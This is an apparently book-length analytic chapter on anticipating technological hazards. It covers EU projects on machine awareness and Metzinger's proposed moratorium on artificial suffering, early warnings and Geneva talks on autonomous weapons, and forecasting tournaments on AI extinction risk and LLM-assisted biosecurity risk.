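The call did not define awareness, except as something more than sophisticated sensing and existing AI. The EIC chose eight projects, with a total budget of €27 million, and their teams interpreted the word very differently. *Awareness in robotics* (Della Santina, Hernandez Corbato and colleagues, 2024) describes all eight. SymAware's goal was for drones and cars to keep track of their surroundings, other agents' intentions and possible dangers. In METATOOL, awareness included a robot's ability to monitor its own confidence as it used or invented tools.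 The ASTOUND team used "awareness" and "artificial consciousness" as near synonyms, while the EMERGE team, which worked on swarms and soft robots, contrasted awareness with consciousness.

Elamrani (2025), in *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness*, separates functional consciousness, the information processing that goes with experience, from phenomenal consciousness, what the experience feels like. This difference matters for any assessment of harm. An engineer can test whether a robot monitors its own confidence, but there is no agreed test for whether the robot feels anything.

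### A scenario worked out from the call

The scenario below is invented to show how to identify a hazard from a funding call. It is not a forecast, and none of the eight projects proposed the system it describes.

| Step | What the call provides | What the illustration adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated aim | Aware machines that people accept as partners | A voice assistant for staff and residents in a care home |
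| Technical assumptions | Machines can have awareness, and it improves their work | Tracking its own attention and the resident's makes the assistant more helpful |
| Possible system | Chatbots and decision support are among the examples | The assistant advises on medicines and talks about what it has noticed |
| Setting of use | Surgery and disorders of consciousness are among the examples | A night shift with one nurse for 40 residents |
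| Hazard | A general requirement to consider ethics | The nurse mistakes talk of awareness for understanding and checks less often |
| Early sign | Prototypes should allow an evaluation of their awareness features | In trials, people accept more wrong advice when the assistant talks about its awareness |

Before the product is sold, researchers could look for this early sign by giving two groups of nurses the same advice in a simulated ward, with only one version of the assistant talking about its own attention. Suppose each version makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 pieces of advice. If the nurses miss 30% of the plain version's mistakes and 45% of those made by the version that sounds aware, six mistakes get through in the first group and nine in the second. That would be 50% more harmful mistakes, even though both versions are equally accurate.

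This hazard does not depend on the project succeeding. Even if the machine had no awareness, people could believe it did and trust it more as a result, which is much the same connection between awareness and trust that the call mentioned. The warning therefore relies on fewer uncertain assumptions than the research program does, rather like Parnas's argument about missile-defence software. A scenario in which the assistant itself suffers would require a machine with real experiences, and nobody would know what early sign to look for.

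A single scenario can also mislead. Someone else could read the same funding call and describe an assistant that notices a confused resident and fetches the nurse in time. Both stories are plausible, but neither shows how likely its outcome is. The trial would have to count the mistakes the assistant prevented as well as those it caused.

### What the projects produced

CORDIS's *A new way to bring consciousness to AI* states that the ASTOUND project "aims to establish consciousness in machines". The project built on the attention schema theory of the Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano, who joined the team. According to this theory, the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, and subjective awareness results from that model. ASTOUND planned to give a chatbot a similar model and to devise a "Turing-Graziano test" for consciousness. *Awareness Inside*, on the project's website,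 argued that deep learning could not deliver human-level intelligence without consciousness.

The project began on 1 December 2022, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT. CORDIS's *Improving social competences of virtual agents through artificial consciousness*, which covers the first year, says that language models had created a new paradigm and that the team was turning to problems such as memory and common sense. The team released DIALOGIC, a tool for explaining complicated documents, in December 2024 and a conversational guide for museums in May 2025. In January 2026 the European Innovation Council (EIC) awarded a further grant to develop DIALOGIC for the insurance industry. The EIC's *ASTOUND* now describes the work as "awareness-inspired" and praises the team's ability to change course "when LLMs reshaped the field", but while it reports useful prototypes, it does not report a conscious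 machine.

The other projects also produced components rather than a new kind of mind. By early 2024, SUST(AI)N, which worked on smart buildings, had developed a processor and tried powering sensors from indoor light. The European Innovation Council's *VALAWAI* describes an open toolbox that helps developers build human values into their programs. CAVAA, a project on awareness in robots and artificial agents, built software for memory and mental simulation, drawing on studies of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. The projects may run for up to five years from October 2022, so not all the final results are available.

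CAVAA came closest to the measure of awareness specified in the call. CORDIS's *Counterfactual Assessment and Valuation for Awareness Architecture*, a report on the work up to March 2025, mentions standardised measures for biological and artificial systems that match people's subjective evaluations. This match could be a weakness. People may judge a machine by how aware it seems, so a measure that matches their evaluations might give a high score to a system that merely talks convincingly about itself, like the assistant in the scenario.

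In the call, the funder asked projects to contribute to the wider ethical debate, and they did. CAVAA brought engineers together with ethicists and philosophers, published on how AI systems can follow human values, and held a workshop in Oxford in May 2025 on AI awareness and privacy. ASTOUND studied bias in chatbots and worked on complying with the EU's AI law. Most of this work would protect users. CAVAA also planned an ethics framework that covered "aware artefacts" themselves, but whether anyone should build such machines received less attention. Della Santina and colleagues ask in their introduction whether it is ethical to give artificial agents awareness, but they do not answer, and they end by recommending awareness as a way to make technology more resilient and adaptable.

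Elamrani, one of their co-authors, later wrote a long review of the ethics of artificial consciousness. She set out to describe the risks and opportunities without taking a side, and made six recommendations for developing it responsibly. But she concluded that artificial consciousness appears "both indispensable and inevitable" for scientific progress. If she is right, there is little point in discussing whether to stop developing it.

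### Metzinger's case for a moratorium

Four months before the EIC opened its call, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it (*Artificial Suffering*, 2021). A footnote in the paper gives Graziano's work as one example of research intended to foster machine consciousness. Judging by its stated aim, ASTOUND was the kind of project Metzinger wanted to prevent.

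Metzinger starts from the principle that nobody should risk increasing the amount of suffering in the world without very good reasons. Conscious machines might suffer, and people could copy them in enormous numbers. There might be no such machines for centuries, or they might come to outnumber humans. Nobody can calculate the risk because there is no good theory of consciousness or of suffering, and Metzinger considers it unethical to run an incalculable risk of this size. He would also fund research to reduce this ignorance, and would shorten, extend or refine the ban based on the results.

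He makes a start on that research by proposing four conditions that any system must meet in order to suffer:

| Condition | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Consciousness | The system has experiences |
| A conscious self-model | It experiences some states as its own |
| Negative valence | Some of those states are ones it wants to end |
| Transparency | It experiences them as simply real and cannot step back from them |

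All four conditions are necessary for suffering, so an engineer who reliably blocked one of them would prevent it. Metzinger does not claim that the four together are enough to cause suffering. As a precaution, he would still give moral consideration to any system with even a rudimentary conscious self-model.

Agarwal and Edelman (2020), in *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering*, suggest how a designer might use this analysis. Their machine would identify only with the fact of being aware. It would still register and avoid damage, but would not experience the damage as happening to itself, much as a person breathes without paying attention to it. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) questions whether a system can keep the useful function of suffering without the suffering itself. If it can't, companies may have a reason to allow suffering. Metzinger fears that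 suffering could become commercially attractive if it made machines learn faster.

One reply to Metzinger is that machines cannot be conscious. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) sorts such objections by how much they rule out. Some critics deny that computation alone produces consciousness but leave open whether a digital machine could be conscious. Others argue that the right kind of computation would be very hard to achieve in a digital machine, and the most extreme argue that digital consciousness is impossible. Only this last objection would remove the risk entirely. The others would make it smaller or more distant, but Metzinger's argument can still hold because he never claims that conscious machines are likely.

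*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) objects that Metzinger's argument rests on a category error. Metzinger writes of the risk of an explosion of suffering, and thinks machine suffering might be very unlike ours, but the paper describes him as predicting an explosion of human-like suffering. To defeat his argument, a critic would have to show that machines cannot suffer in any way.

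The ban's scope is also hard to define. SUST(AI)N, the smart-building project, defined its goal as a form of consciousness called C2, a technical term for a system's ability to monitor itself. A regulator who went by the wording of grant proposals might ban a network of building sensors. Banning only the projects that might create real experience would require a theory of consciousness, which Metzinger says nobody has. He also admits that the research needed to understand artificial suffering could be the first to produce it.

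He moves too quickly from "incalculable" to "unethical", since people often begin research without being able to calculate its worst outcome. The case for a ban is stronger if it rests on Collingridge's idea of corrigibility. Governments can lift a moratorium within months if it proves unnecessary, but nobody can undo suffering that has already occurred. But the same research may help people with disorders of consciousness, and a ban until 2050 could delay that progress by nearly three decades. A narrower rule against deliberately building machines that meet all four conditions would hold back less of this progress, though it would depend on the conditions being right.

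The ban might also miss the systems that now cause most of the concern. Companies built large language models to predict and produce text, not to be conscious. Researchers have since begun to look for signs of introspection and pain in these models. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) cites one such study, by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg. According to its title, language models represent harm directed at themselves and "act to relieve it". Representing harm is different from feeling it, but such findings make it harder for a developer to deny knowingly taking a risk.

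### What funding documents leave out

Funding calls, like DARPA's solicitations, describe what the funder hopes for, and those hopes can change. The 2021 call was for research towards a new understanding of awareness and did not mention generative AI, but the European Innovation Council now presents the eight funded projects as a way to strengthen Europe's position "in the race for future Generative AI". Anyone who read only the later description would misunderstand why the projects were funded. Vision assessment handles this better than forecasting because it treats a promise as evidence of what people want now.

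Official documents may leave out risks on purpose. From 2018 to 2020, Metzinger belonged to the expert group that wrote the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI. By his account, the group removed three long-term risks from its final documents, including artificial suffering and uncontrolled superintelligence, mainly because industry lobbyists thought discussing them would spoil their marketing. Metzinger was an interested party because he wanted those risks included. But if he is right, the omission was political, and an assessor who searched the guidelines for long-term risks would have mistaken it for a lack of concern.

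Public funding documents also contain little about private research. ETICA drew mainly on governments, funders and research institutions, although Stahl and Flick also mention commercial reports. In 2024 ASTOUND's researchers were testing how well GPT-4 and LLaMA2 could track people's mental states, according to *Testing theory of mind in Large Language models and humans* (fjmirandav, 2024). OpenAI and Meta had built those models without money from the call. The change that overtook ASTOUND was already visible in June 2021, because OpenAI had published its GPT-3 paper a year earlier and was selling access to the model.

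## Autonomous weapons foreseen in military roadmaps

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without meaningful human control. By their account, nobody had yet built such weapons. The ETICA researchers had read official documents to find technologies worth studying, whereas these campaigners read military plans as evidence of which weapons armed forces meant to build, and wanted governments to outlaw them before they were built.

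Military planners describe human control in terms of a "loop" of observing, deciding and acting. With a person in the loop, a machine attacks only the targets the person has chosen. With a person on the loop, it picks its own targets but someone can stop it. *Losing Humanity* counted a weapon as fully autonomous if nobody could stop it, or if the supervision was too limited to make much difference.

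### From planned autonomy to legal risk

The campaigners drew on a US Air Force "flight plan" of 2009, two US Defense Department roadmaps of 2011 and a British doctrine paper of the same year:

| Document | What the planners wanted or expected | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Air Force flight plan for unmanned aircraft | Aircraft that observe, decide and act in micro- or nanoseconds while people monitor them | 2047 |
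| US roadmap for all unmanned systems | A gradual reduction in human control and decision-making | The plan ran to 2036 |
| US roadmap for ground robots | "Supervised autonomy" at first, and full autonomy as the ultimate goal | None |
| British paper on unmanned aircraft | Fully autonomous swarms | 2025 |

They also cited military and robotics experts who predicted that such weapons could exist within 20 to 30 years, between 2032 and 2042, and they pointed to precursors. Warships already carried guns that fired automatically at incoming missiles, South Korea had sentry robots on its northern border, and the US Navy was testing a jet designed to land on an aircraft carrier by itself.

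The legal argument rested on two rules of international humanitarian law, that armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants and must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Applying either rule often requires judging another person's intentions. In the report's example, a frightened mother runs towards her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier may understand the scene, but a machine may register two armed people and a third charging. The campaigners concluded that such weapons would probably break the law, that nobody could fairly be held responsible when they did, and that only a ban on developing, producing and using them would be enough.

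The campaigners' argument is weakest where it moves from autonomy in general to autonomy over killing. Much of the autonomy in the roadmaps concerned flying, driving and handling data. The Air Force wrote that political and military leaders would have to resolve legal and ethical questions before machines could make lethal decisions, and the 2011 roadmap for unmanned systems kept decisions about force under human control "for the foreseeable future". Neither statement was a promise, and the campaigners were right that the direction of the plans was clear. On 21 November 2012, two days after *Losing Humanity* came out, the Pentagon issued a directive requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It required senior officials to review some autonomous weapons but did not ban them.

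### The case that a ban was premature

Reason's *Killer Robots* argued that a ban was premature and that autonomous weapons might even protect human rights. It also noted that people disagreed about which weapons counted as autonomous. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, had made the humanitarian case in most detail. He argued that a robot doesn't have to shoot first to save itself and feels no fear or anger. He cited a 2006 US Army survey in which roughly a tenth of soldiers and marines in Iraq admitted mistreating civilians, for example by hitting them or destroying their property unnecessarily. He thought robots might eventually follow the laws of war better than people do, though he did not expect them to be perfect.

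In 2013, Michael Schmitt of the US Naval War College objected to the claim that autonomous weapons are inherently unlawful. He argued that a weapon is unlawful in itself only if nobody could use it lawfully, and that even a machine that cannot recognise civilians could lawfully attack ships on the high seas or tanks in an empty desert. On this view, the law should restrict where commands use such a weapon. The legal argument is good, but it is less reassuring about what armies would do once they owned these weapons, since few recent wars have been fought away from civilians.

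Human Rights Watch (2016) responded to proposals for partial measures by arguing that only an absolute ban could deal with all the dangers, and that states should adopt it before the weapons entered military arsenals. That argument depends partly on whether machines would harm more civilians than soldiers do, which nobody could settle in 2016. A lower error rate alone would not settle it. In an invented example, human crews carry out 1,000 strikes and kill civilians in 10% of them, while machines would do so in 5%. If the machines are so cheap that a commander orders 3,000 strikes, the number that kill civilians rises from 100 to 150. Arkin's argument therefore requires an estimate of how often armies would use the weapons as well as how accurately.

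### The ban on blinding lasers

Campaigners had a precedent for banning a weapon early. In the 1980s and 1990s, several armies were developing lasers that could permanently blind soldiers at a distance. In May 1995, Human Rights Watch published a report on the US research programs, and that year a Chinese manufacturer was advertising a portable laser for damaging eyesight. That October, states meeting in Vienna agreed on a protocol against blinding laser weapons, which became the fourth protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and took effect in 1998.

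The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014) credited the protocol on blinding lasers with preventing their mass proliferation. In *Precedent for Preemption* (2015), Human Rights Watch presented the protocol as a model for banning autonomous weapons, and expected such weapons within "years, not decades". Armies have not fought with blinding lasers on any scale since the protocol, but it is hard to know how much of this is due to it. The warning about the lasers may have helped prevent their spread, but few armies had badly wanted them, so they may have stayed rare anyway.

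Several things made early agreement easier. The protocol prohibits only the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, which it defines by a standard eye test. Armies could keep the lasers they relied on for measuring distances and guiding bombs, even if these sometimes blinded people by accident. They also had plenty of other ways to stop an enemy soldier. The injury was easy to picture and lasted for life. Shortly before the conference, the Pentagon, which had resisted a ban, renounced lasers designed to blind permanently. Even so, agreement took nine years from when Sweden and Switzerland first pressed the issue in 1986.

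The protocol did not ban research or production, so it was a more modest measure than campaigners wanted for autonomous weapons. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, objected that Human Rights Watch had overlooked crucial distinctions between the two cases. The difference in military value seems the most important. A blinding laser is one device with one effect, but autonomy is a feature that armies can add to almost any vehicle or missile, often by changing the software. It could let one operator control many weapons, or let a weapon keep working when an enemy jams its radio link. Blindness can also be measured with an eye test, while no comparable test exists for whether a person's control over an autonomous weapon is "meaningful".

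### What the Pentagon asked researchers to build

Roadmaps describe what military planners want in general, but funding calls are better evidence of what they asked scientists to do. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) examines calls that the US Defense Department issued between late 2007 and late 2023. Suchman also criticized DARPA's Strategic Computing plan in the 1980s.

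The researchers began with 46,175 calls from the US government's grants website, narrowed them to 9,292 from the Defense Department, and kept the 7,187 documents in PDF format. They made the collection searchable and grouped calls with nearly identical titles so they could follow the same program from year to year. They also sorted passages into 40 themes using a topic model, a statistical method that finds words which tend to occur together. To choose documents to read closely, they searched DARPA's calls for "AI", which produced 101 results dated from March 2010 to June 2023, and picked those that mentioned use on the battlefield. Because they selected their examples by judgment, the study can't show how common such calls were, and they describe it as indicative.

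DARPA's requests came close to the abilities that *Losing Humanity* had thought machines would lack:

| Year | What DARPA wanted |
| --- | --- |
| 2010 | A "smart camera" for unmanned vehicles that recognises actions and predicts what people will do next |
| 2019 | Technologies to give US forces "increased lethality in an era of eroding dominance" |
| 2020 | Estimates of the emotions of someone wearing a head-mounted camera, without seeing the person's face |
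| 2021 | Vehicles, ships and drone swarms that can "respond to events not predicted at design time" |

In one example from the 2010 call, a boy carrying an object approaches a soldier, and the camera should predict that he will hand it over. Widder and colleagues point out that in a real war a soldier might shoot him. This is much the same problem as in the example of the mother and the toy guns, and DARPA was treating its solution as a research goal. The 2021 request for machines that cope with unforeseen events addressed the weakness that Suchman and the other critics had found in the Strategic Computing plan. The calls are good evidence that DARPA knew about these limits, but not that anyone overcame them.

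Widder and colleagues found a pattern in military funding calls that they named "one small problem". Funders praise a method, admit that it fails in realistic conditions, and offer money to fix it. One 2018 call cited deep learning's "crippling fragility", and several that year excluded proposals that used it. By 2021, a call for basic research included the prediction, without evidence, that autonomous systems would carry out many cyber tasks within ten years. A forecast of military interest in deep learning based on the 2018 calls would have been badly wrong within about three years.

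They mainly argue that the label "basic research" draws academics into military work while sparing them the moral questions. The 2024 call for a prestigious fellowship defines basic research as research with no specific application in mind, then requires it to be "related to long-term national security needs". An army call for research on laser sensing suggests the results could help aim artillery. Carnegie Mellon University, which receives 42% of its research money from the Defense Department, classed an autonomous military vehicle called Crusher as non-weapons research because the university had not fitted a weapon to it.

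These quotations show that funders had military uses in mind, but not that the researchers' work reached a weapon or that researchers would have chosen different problems with other funding. The study covers what funders requested rather than the contracts they signed, and it acknowledges that looking at the contracts would deepen the analysis. A scientist may add a sentence about national security to a proposal and then do the same work as before. To test the claim, someone would have to follow a sample of grants from the call to the finished research, and then to any weapon that used it.

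DARPA has also tried to anticipate the harm its research might do. In 2023 it asked outsiders how to assess the ethical, legal and social implications of new technologies. The Institute for Progress's *How DARPA Can Anticipate Downside Risk* (2023) proposed consulting widely to list the risks, then estimating how likely an adversary would be to misuse, steal or copy each technology and how much damage could follow. It warned that program managers might play down the risks of their own projects. In July 2024 DARPA's director, Stefanie Tompkins, described an effort to make a kind of conditional forecast of how a program would affect society if it succeeded. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA moves to mitigate possible unintended consequences of AI* (2024), she said that the builders of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, had foreseen online games but not social media. She also complained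 that policymakers often have too little information.

### The forecasts against the weapons of 2026

Whether fully autonomous weapons had arrived by 2026 depends on the definition. Since the 1990s Israel has sold the Harpy, a small aircraft that searches an area for enemy radars, chooses one and dives into it without an operator's approval. It can choose its own target, but only among radars. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones the year before, and that these could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any of the drones had killed someone while operating autonomously.

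According to activists cited in KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, drones able to strike targets independently had been used in a few conflicts by November 2026, but armies had not deployed them widely. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the most common arrangement in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza was semi-autonomous, with people still in control from a distance. The 2012 expectation that such weapons could exist by 2032 to 2042 therefore looks cautious, if anything, and the 2015 estimate of "years, not decades" was about right for isolated cases.

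The British forecast of autonomous swarms by 2025 was partly right. In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Ukrainian units were using small swarms, usually of three drones, that coordinated the timing of their strikes with each other after a person had approved the attack. These swarms were not fully autonomous. The Air Force's date of 2047 is two decades away.

These projections did better than DARPA's 1983 dates for its robot vehicle, but they were easier to meet. They allowed more time and specified much less, since "fully autonomous" is much harder to check than a target speed.

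The warning was less accurate about how civilians would die. Drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, according to UN figures quoted by NPR, but people were still directing the drones. A ban on full autonomy would not have covered most of those attacks. The legal argument in *Losing Humanity* remains largely untested, because few weapons have made the decisions it was about.

### Thirteen years of talks in Geneva

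The campaign soon got governments talking. In 2013 the UN's investigator on extrajudicial killings, Christof Heyns, called for national moratoria on autonomous weapons, and that November the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to hold an expert meeting in May 2014, as Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* recounts. Formal expert talks began in 2017, and in 2019 governments endorsed eleven nonbinding principles.

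UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to start by the end of 2026. Before the conference that November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the United States proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites two EU diplomats who said Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts.

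The negotiators announced a compromise at 4:30 in the morning on 21 November. Governments will "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons, and a group of experts will report in 2028. The compromise lets governments start drafting rules but leaves open whether the rules will be legally binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had asked for binding rules within a year, said it regretted the outcome. Several governments that favoured a treaty had softened their position in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

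The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. But the same convention produced the ban on blinding lasers in 1995 under the same rule. Whether a government uses its veto depends partly on the weapon's military value. Relations between Russia and the West were also much better in 1995 than in 2026, so military value may not explain the whole difference.

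### When early warning is not enough

Governments had some warning about autonomous weapons at the early stage when, according to the Collingridge dilemma, a technology's effects are hard to predict. The warning came at least seven years before the first reported cases in Libya, drew on plans that armed forces had published, and was roughly right about timing. Governments still did not agree on binding international controls, so lack of information was not the only obstacle.

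Important information was missing, most importantly whether machines would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. Supporters of a treaty saw this uncertainty as a reason to act before the weapons were tested in war, while opponents saw it as a reason to wait. More research might have narrowed the disagreement, but it would not have removed the fear of falling behind a rival. Collingridge had warned that competition makes mistakes harder to correct, and here it also discouraged governments from trying to prevent them.

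Control is becoming harder for the reason he gave, entrenchment. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can buy or build some autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to advance autonomous and robotic systems across all the armed services (Trevithick 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*). The command would give these systems a four-star headquarters with an interest in their growth.

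A one-page Pentagon memo of 30 November sets dates for the new Autonomous Warfare Command that are as specific as those in DARPA's 1983 plan, though they are for appointments and paperwork rather than machines. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials are to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December and choose a commander by 7 January. Creating a new combatant command requires authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if legislation does not come. The mission statement concerns speed, scale and cost, and does not mention human control over targets. The command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027, before the experts in Geneva have to deliver their report.

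## Forecasting tournaments on AI hazards since 2022

The campaigners against autonomous weapons warned of a hazard without saying how likely it was. In June 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute began collecting probabilities for more distant hazards, including human extinction. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats, in some cases up to 2100. Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

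About half the participants were superforecasters, people who had predicted accurately in earlier tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within two years. The rest were experts on one of the threats or on catastrophic risk in general. All participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts throughout.

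The institute offered money for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. This works for a question that resolves in two years, but nobody could be paid for correctly predicting extinction. For dates after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predict each other's forecasts and earn more the closer they come. The reasoning is that if everyone else is trying to find the right answer, the best way to predict their answer is to look for the right one yourself. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) had tested the method on questions with checkable answers. Forecasters randomly assigned to it were as accurate as those rewarded directly for accuracy.

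### What the two groups predicted

A catastrophe, in the tournament's terms, kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000. These were the median estimates for 2100, with AI specialists as the experts in the first two rows and specialists on all the threats in the others:

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
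| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other threat, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). Members of each group also disagreed widely among themselves, which the medians do not show. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more.

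Few participants changed their minds during four months of argument. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because decades would pass before any result could embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the distant future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

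Disagreement about when powerful AI would arrive explains only part of the gap between the superforecasters and the experts. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour or transform the economy to a similar degree. When both groups were told to assume this would happen, the superforecasters raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from about 0.2% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high.

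The makeup of both groups gives reason to distrust their forecasts. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common. More than half the experts and about a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out, so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

The wording of a question can also change the answers enormously. In a related survey, members of the public gave a median 5% chance of extinction when asked for a percentage. When the question asked for odds and gave different examples, the median was 1 in 15 million. An employee of the institute expected wording to affect the tournament's participants less, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the tournament did not test it.

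### How the near-term AI questions turned out

By September 2025, the institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Three of them concerned AI benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). A fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

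| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. On the four questions, the experts' probabilities were between 2.2 and 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters'. Together, the results are closer to a single piece of evidence favouring the experts by two or three to one, because language models improved faster than people expected and this pushed all four results in the same direction. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, which overstates the evidence because it treats the questions as independent.

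The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be cheaper than companies could make it in 2024, and they expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually captured. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that participants in an earlier tournament, on the forecasting website Metaculus, underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power. They seem to have had the most trouble predicting what a system could do with a given amount of computing.

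Across all 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individually, neither group did better than predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of all forecasts improved accuracy considerably but still did not beat extending the trend. These simple predictions had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

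We cannot tell from the scores so far whether the experts' 3% for extinction deserves more trust than the superforecasters' 0.38%, even though the experts were less wrong about the benchmarks. The institute checked whether accuracy on the resolved questions was correlated with views of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried than the rest. One group's long-term estimates may still be better than the other's.

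More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and the experts gave 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI", a less demanding standard, was 2060. To meet that standard, a system would have to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn an old Atari game quickly.

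### Epidemic risk as a conditional forecast

In July 2025 the institute published a study that separated two questions the tournament had mostly combined: whether AI would gain an ability, and how much harm would follow if it did. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again under 13 scenarios, each assuming that AI had reached a stated level of ability by early 2026.

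The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the experts' medians:

| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI gives half of non-experts a dangerous laboratory skill | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

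The safeguards were stronger protection against misuse of AI models and a legal requirement that certain suppliers screen their customers and orders. By the experts' estimates, the two together would remove about 90% of the added risk.

Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. When the institute and the research group SecureBio ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. These forecasters were therefore wrong by at least five years about the ability, but that error alone does not show whether they were wrong about the harm.

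A conditional forecast can help with the Collingridge dilemma, because a government can prepare its response to an ability before anyone knows when the ability will arrive. But in this case, AI had met the condition three months before the study came out.

### Combining the chance of an ability with the harm

To get a single figure for the risk, a forecaster has to combine the two estimates. Let *C* be the event that AI matches the virologists by early 2026, and *E* an epidemic in 2028. Then

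P(*E*) = P(*C*) × P(*E* given *C*) + P(not *C*) × P(*E* given not *C*)

The 0.3% in the first row of the table is the left-hand side, the overall risk across futures where AI has the ability and futures where it doesn't. It is not the risk specific to futures where AI lacks the ability, so adding it to the 1.5% would count some of the risk twice.

Suppose a forecaster gives the ability a 10% chance. Futures with the ability contribute 0.1 × 1.5%, or 0.15%. To reach a total of 0.3%, the other futures must contribute 0.15% as well, which means that the risk without the ability is 0.15% / 0.9, or about 0.17%. Now keep both conditional risks fixed and change only the chance of the ability:

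| Chance of the ability | Contribution with it | Contribution without it | Total risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.15% | 0.15% | 0.30% |
| 50% | 0.75% | 0.08% | 0.83% |
| 100% | 1.50% | 0% | 1.50% |

The last row shows the situation after the ability has arrived. The forecaster's total was too low by a factor of five, even though both conditional estimates were as good as before. To correct the total, the forecaster only has to replace the 10% with 100%.

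The 10% is invented, but the study's medians imply something similar. A person who gave both the 0.3% and the 1.5% could not consistently put the chance of the ability above 20%, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Group medians may not be consistent in this way, since the median forecaster can be a different person on each question.

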